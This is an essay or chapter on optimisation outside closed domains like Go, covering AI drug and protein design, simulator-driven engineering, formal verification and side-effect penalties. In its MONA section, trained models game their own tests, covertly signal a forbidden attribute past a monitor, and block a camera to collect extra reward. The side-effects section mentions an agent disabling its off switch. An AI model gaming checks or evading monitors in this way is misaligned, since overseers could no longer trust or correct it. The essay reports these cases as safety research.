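In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins through reasoning and code. A partner company, Onava, made 322 small proteins, each designed to attach to one of five targets in the body. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 35 of them, or 10.9%, bound to the intended target. Eighteen of the 35 bound to IL-17A, a protein involved in inflammation, and only one bound to TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells. When the models redesigned just the binding loops of six antibody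 fragments, 70% of 182 designs bound to their target.

The 287 proteins that didn't bind wasted only laboratory work, but a treatment that failed 89% of patients would be a disaster. The laboratory satisfied the sixth condition at this stage. Specialised software helped choose the candidates, so the figures don't measure what the general models could do alone. Binding is also only the first requirement. A protein that binds to the right target may also bind to several wrong ones, break down in the blood, have no useful effect or be toxic, and researchers still have to test for all of these.

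In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules that they had tested on the bacterium *E. coli*. They then used it to search about 6,000 existing compounds for ones that might stop the bacterium's growth. They tested 99 of the most promising, and 51 did so. One was the antibiotic candidate halicin, which other researchers had investigated as a diabetes drug. It killed several drug-resistant bacteria in the laboratory and cleared infections in mice. Its structure is unlike that of conventional antibiotics, so a chemist who looked only for relatives of known antibiotics would probably have missed it, much as a ban on unusual moves would have excluded AlphaGo's move 37.

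The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a protein to block and to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks it, as a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The researchers mainly wanted to check safety, but they also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. The result is encouraging, but with groups this small, a few unusual patients could have changed the averages considerably. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

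### What each trial phase supplies

Drug developers have to gather information slowly and at some risk to volunteers, while a Go program gets comparable information from the rules of the game and from millions of quick, harmless games. The numbers below are typical ranges, and trials for rare diseases or cancer often differ.

| Stage | Who takes the drug | What researchers learn | What Go provides instead |
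|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | Cells and animals | Whether it has any useful effect and how it is toxic | Defeats that harm nobody |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people, often healthy | Which doses people can tolerate | Rules that state what every move does |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Which dose to use and whether the disease seems to respond | An exact score for every game |
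| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Whether patients do better than with a placebo or existing treatment | Replays from the same position |
| Phase 4 | Thousands of patients, after approval | Rare and delayed harms | A game that is over when it ends |

Nobody can undo a dose, so researchers in Phase 1 trials usually start far below the dose they expect to need and raise it in small steps. That way, the first sign of harm is likely to be mild. AlphaGo Zero didn't need this precaution, so it could begin with completely random moves.

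A Go program can return to the same position and try two different moves, but a doctor who gives a patient one treatment never finds out what the other would have done. Phase 3 trials make up for this by assigning patients to treatments at random, which makes the groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. In the example of the 100 patients, a coin toss would have spread the visibly sicker ones about evenly between the groups, and the drug's benefit would have tended to show. Random assignment helps researchers identify the better treatment for the group as a whole, but not necessarily for each patient.

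Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that a trial giving it to 3,000 people will include no such injury. So researchers continue to watch for problems after approval, when ordinary patients are the ones who discover a harm.

A treatment policy such as the AI Clinician's could go through similar trials, but the results would cover less than they do for a drug. Every patient in a drug trial takes the same molecule. A policy with 25 possible actions and ten decisions can produce about 95 trillion courses of treatment, so a trial could measure patients' average outcomes but would leave out most of the courses the policy might later choose. The developers would also have to leave the policy unchanged after the trial, because retraining it on new records would give patients a policy that nobody had tested.

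## Engineering: when the simulator is not the world

A drug has to be tested in patients before anyone knows how well it works, but an engineer can let a simulated bridge collapse a million times before building one. During the search, a simulator can be almost as closed as Go. But the design it finds then has to work with real steel or electric current, which the simulator models only approximately.

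### Why harder search picks bigger errors

Suppose a simulator gives every design a score equal to its true merit plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, so about two thirds of the scores are within σ of the true merit. If all the designs are equally good, the search picks the one with the largest positive error.

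About one normal error in 100 exceeds 2.3σ, and about one in a million exceeds 4.8σ. The average error of the winner is slightly larger:

| Designs tried | How much better the winner looks than it is, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ |

For N designs, this average stays below σ × √(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. The average keeps growing with N, but slowly. If σ is 2% of a bridge's strength, the best of a million designs looks, on average, almost 10% stronger than it is.

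An ordinary safety margin may not cover this error. A margin of 3σ is enough for 99.9% of designs that an engineer picks without looking at the scores. But if the engineer picks the highest-scoring of a million equally good designs, the error in its score will almost certainly exceed 3σ.

Designs also differ in true merit, so a search selects partly for merit and partly for error. Suppose merit and error each have a standard deviation of σ. The top-scoring design out of 100 then scores about 3.5σ above average, and the top-scoring design out of a million scores about 6.9σ above. In both cases, half of that lead is true merit and half is error. A larger search therefore finds a better design, but the design's score overstates its merit by more.

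The outcome is worse if the simulator is usually accurate but occasionally very wrong. Suppose one design in 10,000 triggers a simulator fault that adds 20σ to its score. A search of 100 designs has about a 1% chance of including such a design. A search of a million will include about 100, and one of them will have the highest score.

In Go, σ is zero for a finished game, because counting the board gives the exact result. A program's estimates during the game can be badly wrong, as KataGo's were when it was about to lose a ring of stones, but the final count exposes the mistake. Engineers can get a similar check by building the winning design and measuring it. That measurement played no part in choosing the design, so it isn't biased in the design's favour. Four projects show how much this check matters.

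### Radio chips that work without an explanation

Radio chips contain small metal structures that guide high-frequency signals between circuits. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* explains that engineers usually start from a known layout and adjust it until it handles signals as they want. In inverse design, engineers specify the behaviour they want, and a computer searches for a shape that produces it.

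In 2024, Emir Ali Karahan and colleagues at Princeton used inverse design to create broadband amplifiers, which strengthen signals across a wide range of frequencies. Their shapes look random. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the research, told SciTechDaily, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

The team built the chips and measured them, so nobody had to trust the simulator's score or understand the layout. This matters because the method also produces failures. Electronics For You's *AI Driven Design of Advanced Wireless Chips* reports Sengupta's warning that the AI can generate elements that don't work as intended and still needs human oversight. When a prototype fails, the team loses money and time, but nobody is hurt.

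A measurement shows only how a part performs under the test conditions. An engineer who knows why the part's shape works can often predict what will happen when it heats up or is made slightly too wide. If nobody can explain the shape, the engineer has to test each of these cases.

### A plasma controller trained in simulation

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have broken into charged particles. Researchers hope to use tokamaks to produce energy by nuclear fusion. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network in a simulator to control the plasma in TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. The network reads the machine's magnetic sensors and sets the voltages of 19 coils, 10,000 times a second.

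The reward measured how close the plasma came to its target current, position and shape, and the team deliberately didn't specify how to reach those targets. When they asked only for a steady position and current, the system produced a less elongated plasma, which removed an instability that makes stretched plasmas drift up or down.

The simulator left out how heat and current spread through the plasma, and the team knew it was inaccurate in some conditions. They ended any simulated run that entered these conditions and gave it a large penalty, so the network learned to avoid them. They also knew that the real power supplies could get stuck at zero when a coil's current changed direction. After they penalised currents near zero, the network learned to use a higher voltage to pass through zero. This kind of conservative planning is useful because it leaves the network free wherever the simulator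 is reliable, but it protects only against known errors.

Degrave and colleagues then ran the network on the real machine without further training. In the basic test, the goal was to keep the current within 5,000 amperes of its target and the plasma's edge within 2 centimetres. Over 0.9 seconds, the typical errors were 620 amperes and 0.75 centimetres. The team inferred the edge from magnetic measurements, using a method that usually agrees with camera images to about 1 centimetre, so the true error may have been somewhat larger. In another test, the network held two plasmas in the machine at once for the full 0.2 seconds.

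Some quantities settled slightly away from their targets. Degrave and colleagues suggest that a network with memory could correct this, but warn that a more powerful network might fit the simulator too closely and work less well on the real machine.

Failure was acceptable because TCV is a research machine. Each experiment also began with a conventional controller, which formed the plasma before handing over control. In a power station, a similar failure could damage the reactor.

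### Detectors that exist only in simulation

Gravitational waves slightly stretch and squeeze space. The American observatory LIGO detects them by comparing laser light from two arms, each 4 kilometres long. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched for better arrangements of lasers and mirrors. They described each design as numerical settings for one large grid of optical parts. Making a mirror fully transparent effectively removes it, so the computer could change the whole layout by changing the settings. A grid of nine cells has up to 187 settings.

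The search used about 1.5 million hours of processor time and found more than 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's detectors. To make the comparison fair, the researchers first optimised Voyager's own settings for each target.

The search also exposed faults in the score. The program calculated sensitivity at 100 frequencies. With fewer, the search produced detectors with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies and nowhere else. The main score left out thermal noise, the jitter caused by heat in the mirrors' coatings. When the researchers later calculated this noise for their simplified designs, it was far too high in those with short light paths between lightweight mirrors. They raised the minimum path from 10 centimetres to 5 metres, which allows a wider beam that is less sensitive to the jitter, and optimised the designs again.

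A small error in a detector's estimated sensitivity causes a much larger error in the expected number of detections. A detector that is twice as sensitive can detect events twice as far away, so it covers eight times the volume of space. Krenn and colleagues estimate that one design is on average 4.1 times as sensitive to the aftermath of neutron star collisions, and could detect 68.7 times as many of these events. A simpler version they worked out by hand is half as sensitive as the original, so it would detect only about nine times as many.

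The researchers also changed all the parts by random amounts of up to about 0.1%, then retuned the lasers. The designs' sensitivity fell somewhat but didn't collapse. It is not yet known whether anyone could control the mirrors in a real detector.

Unlike the radio chips, several of these designs have an explanation. Krenn and colleagues removed unnecessary parts and identified the physical effects that made the rest work. Other physicists can check these explanations, and the ideas could be useful even if nobody builds the exact designs. But the score could still be wrong, since an explanation may leave out the same noise as the simulator did.

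Krenn and colleagues list three requirements for this kind of discovery: a very large set of possible designs, a fast and reliable simulator, and a well-defined goal. These requirements help predict whether a search will find something, but not whether the result is safe to build.

### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

A chip's floorplan sets the positions of its large blocks, many of which are memory. In 2021 Google researchers published a reinforcement learning method, later named AlphaChip, that places the blocks one at a time. Completing and checking a full design for every attempt would take too long, so the system learns from a proxy cost, a quick score that combines estimates of wire length, density and congestion.

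*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared this score with the results commercial design software gave after routing all the wires. The table shows the results for one circuit, a four-core processor called BlackParrot. The timing column adds up how late signals arrive, so a smaller number is better.

| Method | Proxy cost (lower is better) | Total lateness in nanoseconds | Power in milliwatts |
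|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 3,013 | 4,512 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 1,487 | 4,569 |
| Commercial tool | 1.024 | 356 | 4,429 |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.057 | 1,203 | 4,822 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 868 | 4,485 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 322 | 4,470 |

Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes and accepts bad ones less often as it runs. RePlAce is an academic program that spreads blocks out as if they were electric charges. The layout with the best proxy cost had the worst timing, while the human layout had the worst proxy cost and the best timing. On a smaller circuit, the rankings by proxy cost and by timing agreed somewhat better.

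An earlier paper from the same group had reported that the proxy was a poor guide. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), the method's developers replied that most of the correlations were weak but positive, and that scores used in machine learning often have this weakness. They also objected that the study covered only one circuit, built with old technology, and only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9. Leaving out bad layouts can make a useful score look less useful, but a search makes its final choice among layouts with low proxy costs, so the score has to be reliable for those.

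Goldie and colleagues also argued that the critics had not run the method properly. Cheng and colleagues repeated the work with changes that address most of these objections:

| Google's objection to the earlier test | What the critics did next |
|---|---|
| No pre-training on other chips | Used the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024 |
| 26 programs collecting experience, not 512 | Used 256 |
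| 8 graphics processors, not 16 | Kept 8, citing Google's own recommendations |
| Training stopped too early | Ran 400 rounds, twice the suggested number |
| Only older chip technologies | Added circuits for a 7-nanometre process |

In the new test, simulated annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of nine cases, and a version of AlphaChip had it in the other three. Annealing also produced shorter wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven cases, but AlphaChip had better timing in six. On the larger circuits, human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measurements in five of six cases. AlphaChip also needed far more computing than annealing, using the equivalent of 21,507 processor-hours for BlackParrot compared with 896.

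Google's best evidence comes from chips it has made. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip laid out 10, 15 and then 25 blocks in successive generations of Google's AI processors. They also describe a blind test from 2020, in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 blocks by their final measurements. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the chip designs are confidential and the tools' licences forbid public comparisons.

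Both sides have a stake in the result. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own method, and Andrew Kahng, a senior member of the critics' team, helped create RePlAce. The public tests are good evidence against a general claim that AlphaChip beats older methods. They can't rule out that it does better on Google's chips, where it can train on similar designs. Google's use of the layouts shows that they were good enough to manufacture, but not how much worse the alternatives would have been.

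The dispute is about quality, not safety. A poor floorplan has to pass detailed checks before anyone manufactures it, and Google's own chip engineers took a long time to accept AlphaChip's layouts even after the measurements looked good. Even the critics took their final measurements from software rather than finished chips, so they were using one simulator to check another.

### What short tests leave out

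All four projects optimised how well the device performs when it is new and working. Their scores mostly left out maintenance, wear and unusual failures, and none of the final checks could show how these would affect the device.

| Design | Last check | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Radio amplifiers | Measurements of finished chips | How an unexplained layout ages, or why it might fail later |
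| Plasma controller | Runs of about a second or less | Hours of operation, worn coils or a broken sensor |
| Gravitational-wave detectors | Further simulation | Whether people could build, align and repair them |
| Chip floorplans | Design software, and finished chips at Google | Whether public results apply to Google's designs, and how layouts affect ageing |

Longer tests help less than one might expect. Suppose a manufacturer runs 1,000 copies of a part for 1,000 hours each and none fails. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour, the test rules out rates above about three failures per million hours, with 95% confidence. But at that rate, about 23% of the parts would fail within ten years. If wear makes failure more likely over time, the manufacturer learns even less from the test.

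Testing on real hardware also doesn't guarantee that a design will work elsewhere. Some evolved circuits, for example, have relied on physical effects their designers hadn't modelled. A design that depends on the temperature or quirks of one device may pass every test on that device and fail on another copy of it.

### What 180 million lines of proof cover

Software is the branch of engineering closest to a formal domain, because a processor's instructions have exact definitions. Programmers usually look for crashes by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or damaged inputs. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries, which are code that many programs share.

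Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude turned such tests into proofs for 123 of these libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). For comparison, people spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and sometimes had to fix a library before it could prove anything about it.

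The proofs cover 239 entry points, small test programs that each pass an input to a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the guarantee that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. A memory-safety error occurs when a program uses memory it isn't allowed to, which attackers can often exploit. An assertion is a check the programmer wrote into the code.

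The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits. A fuzzer that tried a million inputs a second for a year would test about 30 trillion. The proof covers every possible input of that size, so within its model it has no sampling error and σ is zero, as in a finished game of Go. The proof also applies to the compiled code, so a compiler bug could not invalidate it.

The model is a RISC-V processor, a particular type of chip, running the operating system Linux. Many things can still go wrong outside it:

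| Outside the proof | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers | An image library returns the wrong picture without crashing |
| Unforeseen uses | An app calls the library's functions in an order that no test program uses |
| Other compiled versions | A phone uses the same source code on a different processor |
| Several threads | Two parts of a program change the same data at the same time |
| Timing | A password check takes longer when more letters are right, which helps an attacker guess |
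| Hardware faults | A stray particle changes a bit in memory |

A program can also satisfy the guarantee without being useful. If a library rejected every input immediately, its test programs would exit normally and the proof would be easy. When an AI system changes code so that the guarantee can be proved, someone has to check that the code still does its job, for example by running the library's ordinary tests.

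Before this project, Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would make formal verification cheap enough for widespread use. He would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code. But the proof may leave out things people care about, as with the program that never crashes but sends its users' files to a stranger.

### Which conditions engineering keeps

The answer changes when a design leaves the simulator, so each condition needs two verdicts:

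| Condition | During the search | After someone builds the design |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known rules | Kept, because engineers wrote the simulator | Weakened by materials, wear and surroundings that the simulator leaves out |
| 2. A success test that measures what people want | Weakened by substitutes such as proxy cost | Weakened, since tests rarely cover a whole working life |
| 3. Faultless enforcement | Weakened by numerical errors and bugs | Kept, because a machine can't break the laws of physics |
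| 4. No effects outside the domain | Kept, if the search runs in a secure sandbox | Lost when the machine starts to operate |
| 5. Results that do no harm outside | Untested | Lost, because people build machines to affect the world |
| 6. Free, repeatable failures | Kept, apart from computing costs | Weakened for prototypes and lost for a bridge or reactor in use |

Verified software does better on the first and third conditions, because a processor follows its written rules far more reliably than a bridge follows a simulation. It still fails the fifth when other people's programs depend on it. For example, a library that never crashes can pass a wrong number to a medical pump, which will then deliver the wrong dose.

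## Restoring some of the missing conditions in open-world tasks

Open-world tasks usually fail several of the six conditions at once, and no single method restores them all. Designers can penalise damage that the success test doesn't count, prepare a system for rules that nobody fully knows, ensure that failed attempts can be undone, and reward only steps that a person can follow. Each method has a drawback, most often that the system completes fewer tasks or misses some of the unfamiliar strategies that made it worth using.

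### A price on lost options

The designer of the box-carrying robot can't list every object it should leave alone. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* replaces the list with a general measure of what the robot can no longer bring about. At each step, the robot receives

reward − β × d, where d = the average over all states x of max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0).

Here s is the state after the robot's action, and b is the baseline, the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing. R(s, x) measures how easily the robot can get from s to x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the robot can ever reach x and 0 if it can't, so d is the share of all states that the action has put out of reach. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for a given d.

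Suppose the robot can undo everything it does in the room except breaking the vase. Each arrangement of robot and box can then occur with the vase either intact or broken. Breaking the vase makes the intact half of all states unreachable, so the penalty is β × 0.5. The score for the short route drops from 7 points to 7 − 0.5β, while the score for the route around the vase stays at 5.

| β | Short route | Route around the vase | Robot's choice | If only the short route exists |
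|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5 | Short | Delivers the box |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | Either | Delivers the box |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | Around the vase | Delivers the box |
| 16 | −1 | 5 | Around the vase | Stays where it is |

The robot goes around the vase once β exceeds 4. If it has no other route, it gives up on the delivery once β exceeds 14, because staying still earns 0. At β = 10 the penalty is 5 points, which happens to equal the vase's worth to its owner. The penalty would be the same for a vase worth 5,000 points, because it measures lost options, not lost value.

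The penalty also grows more slowly than the damage. In a room full of vases, breaking the first puts half of all states out of reach, and breaking each additional vase puts half of the remaining states out of reach. The penalty for breaking ten vases is 0.999β, less than twice the penalty for breaking one. The paper suggests giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from people, which brings back some of the work the penalty was meant to avoid.

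If the list of states doesn't record whether the vase is intact, d is 0 and the robot takes the short route whatever the value of β. No computer can work out the reachability of every pair of states in a realistic room, so the paper proposes using a representative sample, but a sample can give the vase too little weight. If only one sampled state in 100 requires an intact vase, the penalty for breaking it is 0.01β, and the designer needs a β above 200 to protect it. With β that high, the penalty for putting a tenth of the sampled states out of reach is more than 20 points, twice what the delivery is worth.

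### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline matters as much as the size of the penalty. An obvious baseline is the robot's starting state. In one test, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry person, and a robot with this baseline took the sushi off the belt because the world would have differed from its starting state once the person ate it.

Another baseline is the world in which the robot never acted. In a second test, the robot earned points for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. Under several versions of the penalty, it collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing.

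The stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, avoided both problems. It penalizes the robot for a broken vase only once, as the sum above requires. But doing nothing isn't always harmless. A robot driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the car would have crashed anyway.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found another gap in the stepwise penalty. A robot has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty penalizes the robot for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the robot is outside, the broken vase counts as the default outcome, so the robot has no reason to go back and close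 the door. The paper therefore recommends comparing with a world in which the robot had done nothing since the start of the task. But some robots returned the rescued vase to the belt under that baseline, so a designer has to know which mistake is more likely in the task.

### Goals chosen at random

Attainable utility preservation measures lost options by goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give an agent some extra goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

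reward − λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|) ÷ (sum of Qᵢ(nothing)).

Qᵢ is the total future reward the agent could collect for extra goal i after an action, and λ scales the penalty. Suppose the Q values for three extra goals are 4, 3 and 3 after doing nothing, and 2, 3 and 4 after some action. The changes are 2, 0 and 1, so the penalty is λ × 3/10.

The extra goals can be random. The idea is that breaking expensive factory equipment interferes with so many goals that it probably interferes with the one people really have. In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. The full method passed all five of the researchers' tests, while relative reachability failed two, including one in which the agent could disable its own off switch. Relative reachability penalises only lost options, and an agent that stays switched on loses none. Turner and colleagues penalise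 gains as well, so disabling the switch brought a large penalty. They expect relative reachability would also pass if it used their baseline and penalised gains too.

The penalty weight λ again has an upper limit. In these tests, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, after which the agent could pursue no extra goal. The fraction in the formula was then 1, so finishing earned 1 − λ, and no agent finished when λ was above 1.

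Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, wrote that both penalties needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. They built such a world, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns points for building or removing some patterns, and its side effects are the changes it causes to green cells, which don't affect its score. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the method in this game with a single extra goal, which a network derived from random exploration.

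| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

The method reduced damage in every task, often without reducing reward, but at best it left more than a quarter of the damage. Agents trained with a cruder penalty for every changed cell caused fewer side effects in two of the static tasks, but usually earned no reward when new cells appeared at random. Turner and colleagues tested the agents in the same worlds they had trained in, and the agents could still do serious damage while learning. When the researchers raised λ, the weight of the method's penalty, far enough, the agent stopped moving.

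### Judges in place of goals

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts this penalty to language-model agents. Other language models score each possible action on criteria such as harm and honesty, and the penalty adds up how far its scores are from those of a cautious default action.

Their method also sets λ automatically. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of violations, say 15%. With the researchers' settings, λ rises by 0.085 after a step with a violation and falls by 0.015 after a step without one, so the two changes balance when 15% of steps contain a violation. In a text adventure game, avoidable ethical violations fell from 21.5% of steps to 12.7%, with about the same reward. A target of 5% reduced them to 6.2%, but the average reward fell from 54 to 39.5.

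The controller learns from violations, so it works only if some occur and are detected. Overman and Bayati say it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A hospital could use it to reduce needless blood tests, but not to prevent fatal doses, because the controller would find the right λ only after a few had occurred.

### Training in many slightly wrong worlds

A penalty on lost options does not help if the system is wrong about what its actions do. When nobody knows the rules exactly, designers can train the system in many versions of a simulator, each with different values for uncertain quantities such as friction, weight and sensor delay. A trick that works only at one level of friction then gets little reward on average. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand this way, and the hand could then solve a real Rubik's Cube, though it often failed.

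If 25 simulators make independent errors with standard deviation σ, the average of their scores has an error of σ/5. The top-scoring design among a million equally good ones then looks better than it is by about 1σ, instead of 4.9σ with one simulator. This takes 25 times as much simulation, and the system may choose a slower strategy because it works in every simulator.

Errors that all the simulators share do not shrink. If all 25 leave out rust, they all overrate the same rusting bridge. Designers can vary only what they know they are unsure about, so this method makes known gaps in the rules more like ordinary risk but leaves unknown gaps unchanged.

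### Proofs about a model of the world

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose a stricter approach in which an AI system may use any means, but must supply a proof that each action meets a written safety requirement. Secure hardware does not act without that proof. For instance, a machine that makes DNA would start only after checking a proof that the sequence was harmless. As with Lean, nobody has to trust the system that wrote the proof, and one proof checker they cite is only 300 lines of code.

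David Dalrymple and colleagues described a general form of this idea in 2024. It combines a mathematical model of how actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both.

The guarantee is only as good as the model:

chance of harm ≤ chance of harm if the model is right + chance that the model is wrong.

If a proof limits the first term to one in a million, but the model has a 1% chance of being wrong in a way that matters, the total limit is still slightly more than 1%, and a better proof can't bring it below 1%.

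Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with one, a prover would need far more accurate data about the starting conditions than anyone can collect. Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving a DNA sequence harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because people don't know what much of human genetic material does.

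Supporters reply that formal methods have been rare because they took so much labour, which AI is now removing. They also expect people to face much more capable adversaries, against whom ordinary testing will not be enough. The first prediction has held up well, as Claude's 180 million lines of proof about software libraries show. But making proofs easier to produce doesn't answer Dickson, who doubts the model rather than the prover's ability to do the work.

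A better reply is to model less of the world. Proving that a drone's motor stays off outside a permitted area requires a model of the motor, its controller and the location signal, but not of everything the drone might hit. The guarantee is narrower as a result, since the drone can still hurt someone inside the permitted area.

The largest public programme of this kind has moved towards tasks where the model is most reliable. ARIA, a British government research agency, launched Safeguarded AI under Dalrymple to show that AI with mathematical guarantees could do useful work in safety-critical industries. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme would broaden its mathematical toolkit instead of funding specialised AI systems to use it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists as cancelled the part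 meant to develop a general-purpose workflow. Nora Ammann has since become director, and ARIA plans to demonstrate the toolkit in cybersecurity.

### A way back from failed attempts

In an open-world task, the designer can make some failures easy to undo by saving the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that AI agents use into five classes by how fully someone could reverse their effects. Of the 203 tools outside the safest class, they put 115 in the least reversible one. Sending a message belongs there even if the agent can delete the message later, because someone may have read it.

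Saved copies offer limited protection because restoring one can erase other people's work along with the agent's edit. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let another writer change it afterwards, and then restored the saved version, which removed both changes. Merging the versions solved this when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping changes.

Agreeing on what counts as reversible is also hard. Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and matched the original class for only 75. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who would have to repair it. Designers should therefore test the recovery procedure on the actual system before relying on it.

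### Approving steps before their results

A plan can do harm even if every step looks acceptable. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), addresses plans in which an early step sets up a later cheat.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the sum of all later rewards, so it reinforces any opening move that eventually pays off. With MONA, training adjusts each action to increase only

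immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what it leads to. The system can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step.

In the first of three environments, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Suppose easy tests and thorough tests each earn 1 point for being correct, and the program then earns 1 point on the easy tests but 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training rewards the model's test-writing according to the total, which is 2 points with easy tests and 1.6 with thorough ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA rewards the test-writing only for the tests' correctness, which earns 1 point either way, so the model has no reason to make them easy. In ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced programs that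 scored higher than MONA's on the model's own tests but lower on the researchers' hidden tests.

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and decided from the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an identical English teacher's finances with suspicion. The monitor detected almost none of this, and its penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary model's accuracy fell sharply. The MONA model's accuracy did not change and was about as high as possible without using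 nationality.

The third was a grid world in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that blocked the camera with one box could push both boxes in and earn a second point, which offset the penalty for up to 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and finished.

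The approval must not depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a frozen copy of the loan model would decide, the hidden signals came back. MONA also doesn't prevent one-step cheats, such as writing a program that stores the expected answers. The designer therefore has to keep each step small enough that a person can judge it and it can't do unacceptable harm.

MONA's main drawback is that it can rule out good strategies no one foresaw. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA, because experts didn't foresee its value. An overseer who thinks a move is a mistake gives it low approval, so the system never learns that the move wins. In Go, this would only weaken the system's play, but in a task with an unreliable score, the same restriction also removes strategies that only appear to win.

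Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes had limited consequences. The break-ins of 2026 weaken that advice for agents with access to real networks.

### Asking a person about the odd steps

MONA shapes what a system learns, while Arbital's proposal to flag unusual steps for a person to check applies later, when the system is in use. If building a burrito with microscopic machinery really had fewer side effects than cooking, the system could propose it and a person could approve it. Flagging can therefore allow a strategy that a complete ban on novelty would exclude and that a system trained with MONA might never have learned.

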